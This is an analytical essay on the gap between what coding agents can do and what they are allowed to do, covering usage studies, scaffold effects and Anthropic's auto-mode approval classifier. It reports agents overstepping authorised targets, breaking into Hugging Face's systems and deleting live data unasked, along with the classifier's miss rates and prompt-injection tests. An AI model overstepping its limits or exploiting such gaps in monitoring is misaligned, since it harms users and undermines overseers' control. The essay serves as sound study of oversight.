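*SWE-chat*, a Stanford study by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), independently found much the same pattern of turn lengths in Claude Code as Anthropic reported. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile 55 minutes. The study collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories, and about 69% of the sessions were from Claude Code. The developers had volunteered to publish their logs, so they are early adopters rather than typical users.

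The dataset also shows what users catch when they supervise agents. Users interrupted or pushed back after about half of their prompts, mostly with corrections and reports of failure. They committed (saved to the project) only 59% of the code that agents wrote. When the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, Baumann and colleagues found 3.8 times as many new security vulnerabilities per line as in code that people wrote themselves. Some of the discarded code was surely a draft, but these results indicate that the agents still needed supervision.

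The two sources disagree about whether Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that it does, especially on complex tasks. In the Stanford data, it asked in about 3% of turns and users interrupted in about 4.5%. The studies' users, models and definitions differ, so I would not put much weight on either ranking. But if the Stanford figures are closer to current practice, agents rely on users to catch mistakes more than Anthropic's study implied.

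Two smaller sources suggest why developers stay involved. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined changes that GitHub's coding agent proposed to real projects. For most types of change, developers were more likely to accept the result if someone had intervened, with a median of two rounds of exchange. However, developers may intervene mainly in work they already expect to keep. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) attribute the continued limits on autonomy to unintended edits, subtle bugs and agents that drift beyond the task. The 21 engineers they surveyed found it frustrating to set the right level of autonomy, and their preferences changed over time.

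A user's skill matters as well as her trust. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A prompt from a novice at the task set off about five actions, and one from an expert about twelve. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level and above. These figures exclude "headless" use, in which programs rather than people start the agent. Headless use is a substantial share of activity and probably includes much of the least supervised work, so the figures understate how much autonomy agents exercise.

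The clearest evidence of slow adoption comes from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's staff with outside users during one week in June. Around two-thirds of outside users never had two agents working at once, compared with only 10.7% of staff, and 28.6% of staff had five or more working at once at some point. If capability alone decided how people use agents, people with the same model would use it in similar ways. But OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and plenty of training, and may also have models that outsiders lack, so caution doesn't explain the whole difference.

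Outside users are catching up in what they ask for. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request for work that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. A model estimated those hours from the prompts, and OpenAI treats the thresholds as directional rather than exact, according to Virtualization Review's *Codex study points to work's agentic AI future with some surprises* (2026). The figures also count requests whether or not the agent completed them. Still, many users now request tasks well beyond the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6.

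Even a company that wants its staff to use agents heavily runs short of human attention. At Anthropic, interactive agents worked six hours for every employee hour by August 2026, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half the working week. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that agents spend about 80% of session time waiting for human input. Much of the waiting may be for someone to decide what to do next or to check what the agent has done. Even with looser permissions, someone would still have to make those decisions, and would have to check the work unless it were reliable enough to go unread.

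### How much of the gap do deployers withhold?

None of these sources estimates how much of the gap comes from withheld autonomy, slow adoption or unreliability, so any percentages would be guesses. For coding agents, though, there is enough evidence to rank the three causes roughly by size.

Unreliability probably accounts for most of the headline gap. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the time horizon by nine-tenths, even without accounting for messy tasks or serious mistakes. Users also constantly correct agents, which fits this explanation. For someone who needs dependable work, this part of the gap is not latent autonomy, and changing the settings to allow more of it would mostly produce errors.

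Slow adoption seems to come next. The Claude Code users in Anthropic's study could turn on full auto-approval, yet even after 750 sessions they left it off in most sessions. Some were right to be careful, so slow adoption overlaps with unreliability. But the differences between novices and experts, and between OpenAI's staff and its customers, are too large for the model's limits alone to explain.

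The autonomy that deployers strictly withhold seems to be the smallest part of the gap. Anthropic found that missing credentials or access made up 12% of Claude's reasons for stopping on its own, and requests for approval made up 11%. Claude stopped more often to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather test results and other diagnostic information (21%). These figures probably undercount withholding, because an approval prompt in the middle of a turn doesn't always end the turn, and because they leave out the effect of default settings, which Anthropic loosened in August 2026.

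The order may be different outside software, which made up nearly half of the API tool calls in Anthropic's sample, while no other field made up more than a few per cent. Hospitals and banks may withhold a great deal of autonomy, but there are few measurements of what agents could reliably do there. The fact that 80% of API calls had a safeguard doesn't show how much useful autonomy is withheld either, since a safeguard that blocks only bad actions withholds none.

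A developer could measure how much usable autonomy approval steps withhold by removing them at random from comparable, low-risk tasks and having people judge the finished work without knowing which tasks had approvals. Equally good work without approvals would mean they had been withholding autonomy the agent could handle, while worse work would mean they had been making up for its mistakes.

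## Does withheld autonomy build up, and how quickly could it be put to use?

Withheld autonomy grows whenever models improve and permissions stay the same. METR estimates that the 50% time horizon of leading models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. A rule that limits an agent to an hour's worth of work therefore withholds more autonomy every few months.

Time horizons measure performance in tests, and on that evidence the first premise looks easy to meet. But an agent that works alone inside a company also needs a suitable scaffold, checks that catch its worst actions, and people who know when to trust it. Only some of these improve during a restraint. When the restraint ends, somebody has to build whatever is still missing, which slows the release.

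### Missing agency and withheld autonomy

The idea that agents might have their own overhang goes back to the months after GPT-4 came out. *The Agency Overhang*, a 2023 LessWrong post, described language models that beat people at many quick mental tasks but could hardly carry out a plan with many steps. The post used "agency" to mean the ability to make and carry out complex plans, such as running a software company or a research programme on cancer treatments.

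Models could already think quickly and lacked only the ability to plan. A new training method might supply that ability, and so might a scaffold like AutoGPT, a program that had GPT-4 write prompts for itself in a loop. The change might come suddenly during a training run, or over weeks or months. Either way, a system that had seemed harmless would soon be able to gather money and computing power and manipulate large groups of people. Testing a model without a scaffold therefore could not establish that it was safe. A model that programmed well might also write better scaffolds for itself with little computing power.

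The post recommended that labs stop training more powerful models, since each one would widen the gap, and study agency first in weak models such as GPT-3. It did not recommend building agents quickly to use up the gap, the equivalent of racing ahead because of hardware overhang.

One reader who had tested AutoGPT expected that a GPT-4 with a longer context and small refinements would plan very well. Progress took longer and was not sudden. Time horizons have grown fast since 2023, but over many generations of models, and no single scaffold produced the expected improvement. Still, most readers in 2023 would probably have been alarmed to learn that time horizons would double every four months or so.

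When a company withholds autonomy, the agent can already do the work, as ExxonMobil's data-repair agent could. A developer can also run such an agent without restrictions in a closed test environment and watch what it does. Neither was possible in 2023 because the ability didn't exist. Someone still had to invent the missing part, and nobody could predict when that would happen.

Withheld autonomy could be released faster than the 2023 post warned, because releasing it requires no engineering, and the release should also be less of a surprise. The two kinds of gap can combine, though. If someone improves an agent's scaffold in the month after its permissions widen, its latent autonomy also rises, without any new model.

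### How much do scaffolds and further training add?

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first broad attempt to measure such gains. They collected published results on tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning, which is a short round of extra training. To compare them, they asked how much more computing power a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and reaching that score without it would take compute C′, then

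$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

In one case, researchers fine-tuned a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, which took about 0.1% of the compute used in its original training. The model then beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates.

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. But running the improved system could be expensive. One agent scaffold improved results on a programming test by as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would, but it cost about 80 times as much to run. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. They also pointed out that most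 enhancements help in one area, while extra training helps nearly everywhere, so an enhancement that matches a fivefold increase in compute on one benchmark does not make a model as good overall as one trained with five times the compute.

The choice of scaffold mattered a great deal for models of that period. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds that all ran GPT-4o on the same 300 software issues. Together they solved 184 issues, but the best scaffold solved only 147, so it missed a fifth of the issues that GPT-4o solved in at least one scaffold. Some of that gap is probably due to chance, since an agent that attempts the same issues twice rarely solves exactly the same ones.

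Newer models seem to depend less on their scaffolds, at least for routine repairs. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports scores of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold. The range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together is only 73.2% to 77.6%, and some of that spread may come from the difference between the two models.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the pattern directly by running ten open-weight models in a plain scaffold and an elaborate one. On repairing known issues, the advantage of the elaborate scaffold shrank from 6 percentage points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 for the strongest, and the strongest DeepSeek model scored almost the same in both (33.7% and 34.3%). But on ProgramBench, where the agent has to write a whole program, weaker models gained little from the elaborate scaffold while the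 strongest gained 7 to 9 points. In one case that Hu and colleagues picked out, an agent in the plain scaffold made 133 probes of the program it had to copy and passed a quarter of the tests, but in a better scaffold it made 43 probes and passed 68%.

Long, open-ended jobs are the ones people hesitate to hand over to AI agents. If scaffolds help strong models most on those jobs, latent autonomy, and with it the overhang, could grow after a model's release even if the model doesn't change.

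*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) also found that better models can depend more on their scaffolds, contrary to its prediction. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. On its harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points across three scaffolds. This gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, which may explain some of the gap.

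METR's results suggest the opposite, and they bear more directly on unattended work. They show no clear advantage for commercial products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex over METR's plain scaffolds, although many people assume the products must get more out of a model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a simple loop in 50.7% of resampled comparisons, or about half. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's own scaffold in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. Developers build these products for people who check in often, so GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering to save the changes for a user who wasn't there.

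The largest recent gains came from fixing a scaffold that had been limiting the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. Its official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with this scaffold. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of dropping them, the same model scored 38.3% and produced a sixth as much output.

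*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, shows the same effect in a stronger model. GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The better result also cost less ($19,000 against $26,000).

An evaluator who relied on the first set of numbers would have badly underestimated both models. But OpenAI already used the two settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so users of those products already had the benefit. The apparent stock of unused autonomy was mostly a difference between how the benchmark and OpenAI's products ran the models. Some companies that build their own agents on OpenAI's models may still have the settings off, and they could gain a lot in an afternoon by turning them on.

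Such fixes also do not transfer automatically. When Hu and colleagues added a feature that compressed the agent's history, which resembles one of OpenAI's two settings, scores on ProgramBench fell by 4 to 5 points, apparently because the agent lost details it needed later. But *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a small prompt change that helped GPT-5.6 Sol beyond the environment that inspired it. The change also raised costs, and it is unclear how much of the gain came from better procedure rather than extra computation.

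For a strong model that already runs in a decent product, a better scaffold probably adds a few percentage points on ordinary software work and perhaps ten on long, open-ended jobs. New models usually add more. In the survey's figures, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in the same scaffold raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. Most of the growth in withheld autonomy therefore comes from new models, which developers keep training while they withhold autonomy.

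### What grows only with use

Reliability in real settings is harder to build up before release. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls this the capability-reliability gap. Their main example is self-driving cars, which collected data on easy roads, were improved by engineers using that data, and then moved on to harder roads. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours, but the cars needed more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last.

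Agents that book travel or answer customers fall in between. Their mistakes are less serious than a crash, but still too serious for a company to let the agents learn freely by trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an agent may have to go through the loop separately in each sector, or even in each company. In a newer paper, described by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), they and their coauthors propose that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

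Their essay uses a hospital tool to show what laboratory work can miss. Epic, a maker of medical-records software, had a model for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. A stronger model with the same input would have failed in the same way. A hospital that waits a year to use an agent gets a better model, but it hasn't learned how that model fails on its own wards.

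Most withholding is milder than that. An agent that stops for approval still does the work, and every approval or refusal leaves a record that its developer can learn from. Developers can also test an automatic permission check on past actions and compare its decisions with the ones people made. But supervised use can't show what an agent does over many hours when nobody intervenes, or how users behave once they stop watching, and a sudden release would create both conditions.

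Developers can also train some kinds of reliability into a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. If the result holds up, switching models removed a failure that might have justified a great deal of supervision. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and a model that passes this test may still overstep in other situations. OpenAI also based the test on an incident in which agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so it still learned what to fix by seeing agents go wrong.

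Restrictions may also slow the buildup of withheld autonomy by costing the developer money. PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* cites an index from the finance-software company Ramp, in which the top 1% of businesses provide the vast majority of AI companies' enterprise revenue. These customers probably want autonomy most, and a developer that withheld it from them for long would lose income and data that it could have put into its next model. Withholding it from everyone else would cost much less. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, told PYMNTS that most enterprise customers don't use the most advanced models.

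The first premise therefore holds well for software, where models improve quickly, tests catch many errors, and supervised use supplies plenty of data. It is weaker in hospitals and other places where mistakes have serious consequences and evidence comes slowly. There, latent autonomy as measured by a benchmark can grow for years while the autonomy anyone could safely use hardly changes.

### Permissions change quickly and habits slowly

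Loosening a permission takes a keystroke or a single update, while training a new model takes months. In this respect, the second premise fits agents much better than it fits a pause.

A permission has no effect, though, until somebody gives the agent work that uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of a method from its development into products, its adoption by a person or firm, and its diffusion through society. They stress that adoption means use, not availability. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Electricity barely showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around production lines and reorganised the work.

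Surveys from 2025 show a similar difference between having AI and relying on it. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reports from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function, but agent use was still below 10% in almost every function. It also cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis estimating that generative AI was used in 5.7% of working hours by August 2025. That is well above the 2024 range, if the two estimates are comparable. Both figures are about a year old and agents have improved since, so the current shares are probably higher.

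The obstacles are partly psychological. Wharton business school's *Blueprint for AI Agent Adoption* lists whether people believe an agent is competent, whether they trust it despite uncertainty, and whether they are willing to give up control. Changing an agent's settings doesn't directly affect any of these. Skill is another obstacle, even for experts. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in December 2025 that he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined the tools of the past year. He already had access to those tools, and he blamed a "skill issue" for not combining them properly.

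Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest where an organisation has to adopt something new, and weaker where people already have an agent connected to their files and doing their work. Suppose a developer's agent spends the day on a task and stops every few minutes for an approval that she nearly always gives. If it no longer needs those approvals, it can work without stopping for her that same afternoon, and she doesn't have to buy anything or redesign her job. But if she only asks it for small fixes, the change makes almost no difference.

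Uptake could therefore be very uneven. People who already give agents long tasks may use a new permission within days, while a bank that has not decided what its agents are for may take years. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that diffusion is slow and that reliability lags, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's impact. The objection has some force here, because a small group of heavy users could still change suddenly even if diffusion is slow on average.

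### A worked example with invented numbers

The following figures are invented, although the growth rate is close to METR's estimate. At the start, agents can complete tasks of up to 1 hour alone, and that is also what they are allowed to do. Latent autonomy then doubles every 4 months, while permission stays frozen for 12 months. By the end of the freeze, the latent horizon is

$$1 \times 2^{12/4} = 8 \text{ hours}$$

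and the permitted horizon is still 1 hour. If the lack of unsupervised use slowed the growth of usable autonomy to one doubling every 8 months, the figure would be only about 2.8 hours. The rest of the example uses the full 8.

One option is to raise the limit gradually. Suppose permission doubles every 2 months and models keep improving at their old rate. After s months, the permitted horizon is 2^(s/2) hours and the latent horizon is 8 × 2^(s/4) hours. They meet after 12 months, when both are 64 hours. More generally, if the freeze lasts T months, latent autonomy doubles every a months and permission doubles every b months, with b smaller than a, the gap closes after

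$$s = \frac{Tb}{a-b}$$

months. The result is sensitive to the pace. If permission doubled every 3 months instead of every 2, catching up would take 36 months, and if it doubled every 4 months it would never catch up. Even on the 12-month path, the gap in hours widens before it closes. It is 7 hours at the start, 12 after four months and 16 after eight. The ratio between the two falls steadily, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1.

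The other option is to lift the limit at once, and permission then jumps eightfold in a day. Exercised autonomy rises much less if some people had already got around the limit and others are slow to respond. Say that a quarter of all use already escapes it and runs at 8 hours. Before the release, the mean is

$$0.25 \times 8 + 0.75 \times 1 = 2.75 \text{ hours}$$

If a fifth of the remaining use takes up the new freedom at first, another 15% of the total moves to 8 hours. The mean becomes

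$$0.4 \times 8 + 0.6 \times 1 = 3.8 \text{ hours}$$

which is about 1.4 times what it was. Ordinary progress in the models, at this rate of doubling, would lengthen the latent horizon by as much in roughly two months.

Other assumptions give larger jumps:

| Use that already escapes the limit | Share of the rest that takes up the new freedom | Mean before (hours) | Mean just after (hours) | Rise |
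|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | A fifth | 2.75 | 3.8 | 1.4 times |
| None | A fifth | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 times |
| A quarter | Four-fifths | 2.75 | 6.95 | 2.5 times |
| None | All | 1 | 8 | 8 times |

The full eightfold jump would happen only if nobody had already got around the limit and all users responded on the first day. Either leakage or slow uptake alone would make the jump considerably smaller.

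The averages can be misleading, however, because they describe shares of use, not shares of people. If the first fifth of users to respond are the heaviest users, they might account for four-fifths of the remaining use, which would give the result in the table's third row instead of its first. Ramp's finding about the top 1% of businesses makes such concentration plausible.

The harm may also come from a small part of the distribution. In the first row, the median is 1 hour both before and after the release, but the share of use that runs for 8 hours rises from 25% to 40%. If long unattended tasks cause most of the damage, the relevant increase is 1.6 times, rather than the 1.4 times increase in mean task length. The mean also doesn't reflect how many tasks one person can start. A single customer who launched a thousand 8-hour agents on the first day would hardly change an average over millions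 of sessions, but could do more harm than everyone else combined.

Whether such a customer is a new danger depends on the kind of limit. If anyone could switch the limit off, the heaviest users had probably already done so, and the release adds little to the existing risk. If the developer enforced it on its own servers and nobody found a way around it, those users go from 1 hour to 8 hours on the day the limit ends.

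## What could release withheld autonomy all at once?

Agents' autonomy can jump only if something lifts a limit for many users at once. The events that could do this differ in who decides, how many agents they affect, and how much notice everyone else gets.

| Event | Who decides | Agents that change at once | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new default setting | The developer | Every new session whose user never chose a setting | Usually days or weeks |
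| A looser automatic check on the developer's servers | The developer | Every session that relies on the check | None needed |
| A popular third-party scaffold | Its author, then each person who installs it | As many as people install | Little, though anyone can watch it spread |
| A rival's launch | Each company that follows | The users of those companies | The rival's own announcement |
| The end of a government hold | A legislature, regulator or court | Every agent the rule covers | Long for a fixed expiry date, short for a court ruling |
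| Publication of weights | The developer | Every copy that someone can run | As much as the developer gives |
| Theft of weights | The thief | One group's agents at first | None |

The best-documented case is Claude Code's new default, in which a classifier, rather than the user, approves each step.

### How the default changed

Anthropic first offered auto mode on 24 March 2026, as a research preview for Team plans, and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 7 August, it told Pro, Max and Team users that auto mode would become their default in a week. It also stopped charging them for the extra computing that auto mode's classifier uses.

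Enterprise customers, and developers who reach Claude through the API or a cloud provider, had about six weeks longer. Anthropic changed the default for interactive sessions on third-party providers on 25 September and for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan three days later. The change came with a new version of the software, so anyone who delayed updating kept the old default until they did. On 29 September, Anthropic extended the new default to some sessions that programs start with no person present, but it partly reversed that extension on 16 October.

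On 22 October, Anthropic said it would extend the change beyond programming. Auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the default changed for their organisations.

The switch happened between one session and the next for a single user, but took about eleven weeks across all of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic has not said how many sessions changed on any of these dates, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the biggest step was.

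### How the classifier works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the system as it stood in March. Reading and searching files needs no review because it can't change anything. Edits inside the project folder also skip review because users can inspect and undo them through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier before it runs, including shell commands, web requests and work that the agent hands to subagents.

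The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, and Anthropic tuned this step to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the classifier considers it again, reasoning in writing before it decides. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve an action, or the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. A separate check scans those files and pages and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

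The classifier has to determine whether the user authorised the action. A request to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), for example, doesn't authorise the agent to delete those on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

When the classifier blocks something, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If a program started the session and there is nobody to ask, the session ends.

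The second look makes auto mode usable, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked only 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, the second look raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share for the full process could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

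Anthropic sets this balance between interruptions and misses for everyone. Where the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers, a more permissive version would widen what agents could do in every auto-mode session that same day, without users having to install anything or even know about it. Some known changes have instead tightened oversight. Since 23 September, for example, the server-side classifier has also reviewed read-only shell commands.

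### Does it catch more than people do?

Anthropic's case for the change is mainly that people review permission prompts badly. They approve 97% of them, up from the 93% the company reported in March. But when Claude presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time, according to Anthropic. People evidently do object when they are shown something worth reading, though part of the difference may be that plans are wrong more often than single commands.

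To test people's attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

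The testers had little at stake because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. A developer about to lose her own work would probably catch more than 13.6%, but the gap is so wide that even a much more attentive group would have done worse than the classifier. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the total from 89% to just under 90%.

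Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic took sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The safety systems may also have flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons.

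Outside firms tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, so the improvement extended beyond known examples.

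Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material that it reads. None of its 720 attempts against three Claude models in auto mode succeeded, compared with 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review, a similar mode in Codex. This result is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks bypassed and no extra safeguards. Nearly all the resistance must have come from the models themselves.

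Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about coding agents, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worried more about prompt injection, and wanted "more independent confirmation" that Anthropic had solved it. He also described an attack, through a malicious software package, that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

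That preference is sensible because it doesn't depend on the classifier's error rate, but it also prevents more useful work, since an agent without access to a company's database can't repair it. The evidence is good enough to prefer auto mode for a typical user who clicks through prompts, but it doesn't show that an agent is safe to leave alone with anything valuable. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

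### Was this a release of autonomy?

Auto mode barely widened the range of actions agents could take. Users had already been approving nearly every request, and by Anthropic's figures, auto mode's classifier stops more dangerous commands than they did. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that allowed some shell commands in advance, and many of those rules let the agent run almost anything. Auto mode is stricter for some of these users because it suspends the broadest rules while it is on.

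Auto mode did let agents work longer without a person. Under the old default, a developer who started a task and went to lunch would probably come back to find it waiting at an early prompt. In auto mode, she might come back to finished work, or to an hour of work based on a misunderstanding. A classifier that screens for dangerous actions won't stop an agent from building the wrong thing if its actions are harmless. If autonomy is defined as operating without user involvement, auto mode released some of it, even though it also checked individual actions more strictly.

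Many users had already let Claude Code act without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypassing permissions only on isolated machines, and it seems unlikely that a quarter of sessions ran on those. Gusto, a payroll-software company, adopted auto mode partly because engineers tired of prompts were drifting towards turning the checks off altogether. Auto mode restored some oversight for people like them.

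The new default mainly affected people who had never chosen a setting. Some of them had been approving prompts without reading them, and the change probably made those people safer. Others read every prompt and had left the setting alone because it already suited them.

In March, Anthropic said that auto mode was meant for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the trouble. For someone who reviews each action carefully, Anthropic called it "arguably a regression". Five months later, auto mode became the default for a group that includes those careful reviewers. Anthropic justifies this with the tester experiment, which suggests that few users review actions carefully. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a default, but some careful users will get less protection than before unless they notice the change and switch back.

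Nobody outside Anthropic can yet say how much more autonomously people let Claude Code work as a result, because the company does not seem to have published usage data from after the change. The figures it offered in August all come from before it. Among business customers who had already adopted auto mode, users submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to code). In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer describes an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready in the morning. But these customers chose auto mode, presumably because they had long tasks to give it, while people who got it automatically may keep asking for small fixes.

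The staggered rollout would allow a better test. Between 14 August and late September, new sessions started in auto mode on some plans and in manual mode on others. Anthropic could compare how the longest turns changed in each group during that period, excluding users who had already picked a setting. If those turns lengthened sharply on the plans that switched first, but not on the others until their default changed too, that would be good evidence that the old default had withheld autonomy people wanted.

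The October extension to other Claude apps has less evidence behind it. Anthropic notes that its published data are specifically for Claude Code. Programmers can undo most mistakes through version control, but the Claude apps can also take actions that are harder to undo. Since July, for example, customers have been able to let Claude send email through Microsoft 365 if their administrators allow it, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. A classifier that is good at spotting dangerous shell commands may be worse at spotting a tactless message to a client.

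### Scaffolds that spread and rivals that follow

Outside developers can also give agents more freedom than a model's maker offers in its own products. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on the user's own device and connects to their existing messaging services. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. By mid-February it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like (Willison, 2026). By late August it had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks, or separate copies of the code, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

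Those figures measure interest rather than use, since many people star a project they never install and one enthusiast may run several agents. Still, the figures suggest how fast a scaffold can spread without a company behind it or a launch date. The project gained an average of about 2,400 stars a day in its first 82 days and about 1,000 a day over the next six months. Much of the early growth probably came in a few weeks around the start of February.

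AutoGPT had also offered a do-it-yourself agent in 2023, but the models of the time couldn't do much with it. By 2026 models could do far more, so a similar scaffold brought much more autonomy into use. The scaffold did this without improving the model, just by connecting it to people's accounts and letting it act there, which the model's developer might have chosen not to do.

Steinberger published OpenClaw, but how far it spread depended on individual users, who each had to install it, connect accounts and decide what it could access. That effort kept out many people who might have wanted such an assistant. The founder of AI.com advertised a version that would need no technical skill, which suggests he saw unmet demand. Willison found, however, that visitors could only reserve a username. An easy version from a large company could spread much faster. OpenClaw's popularity also strained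 its security work, because the maintainers had to handle a surge of proposed changes and rethink which contributors to trust.

A rival's launch could set off a similar rush among the companies themselves. If one developer lets its agents work unattended and customers get more done, its competitors have a reason to loosen their own defaults. Anthropic and OpenAI both had an automated reviewer by July 2026, so if either had loosened its default, the other could have followed within days. A company without a reviewer would have to spend months building one or let its agents run unchecked.

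There is no good evidence that either company changed its default because of the other. Competition can also favour caution, and Anthropic advertised its lower rate of successful attacks. But if companies loosened their defaults in response to each other, most of the market could follow within a few weeks, even if no company had meant to move that fast.

### Government holds and model weights

A government could require human approval for agents in some field, or hold back a model until officials had examined it. When such a rule ended, every agent it covered would become legally free on the same day.

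If a legal restriction on agents were lifted, little would change at first in a hospital that still had to connect them to its records and test them. Lifting a hold on a general model that people already use would have a more abrupt effect, because customers could select it from a menu. This would resemble what happened on 1 July 2026, when Anthropic began restoring access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had suspended on 12 June, except that a government would have made the decision. At METR's rate of doubling, the time horizons of leading models grow by only about a tenth in 19 days, so almost all of the jump after so short a hold would come from the model's existing lead over the alternatives.

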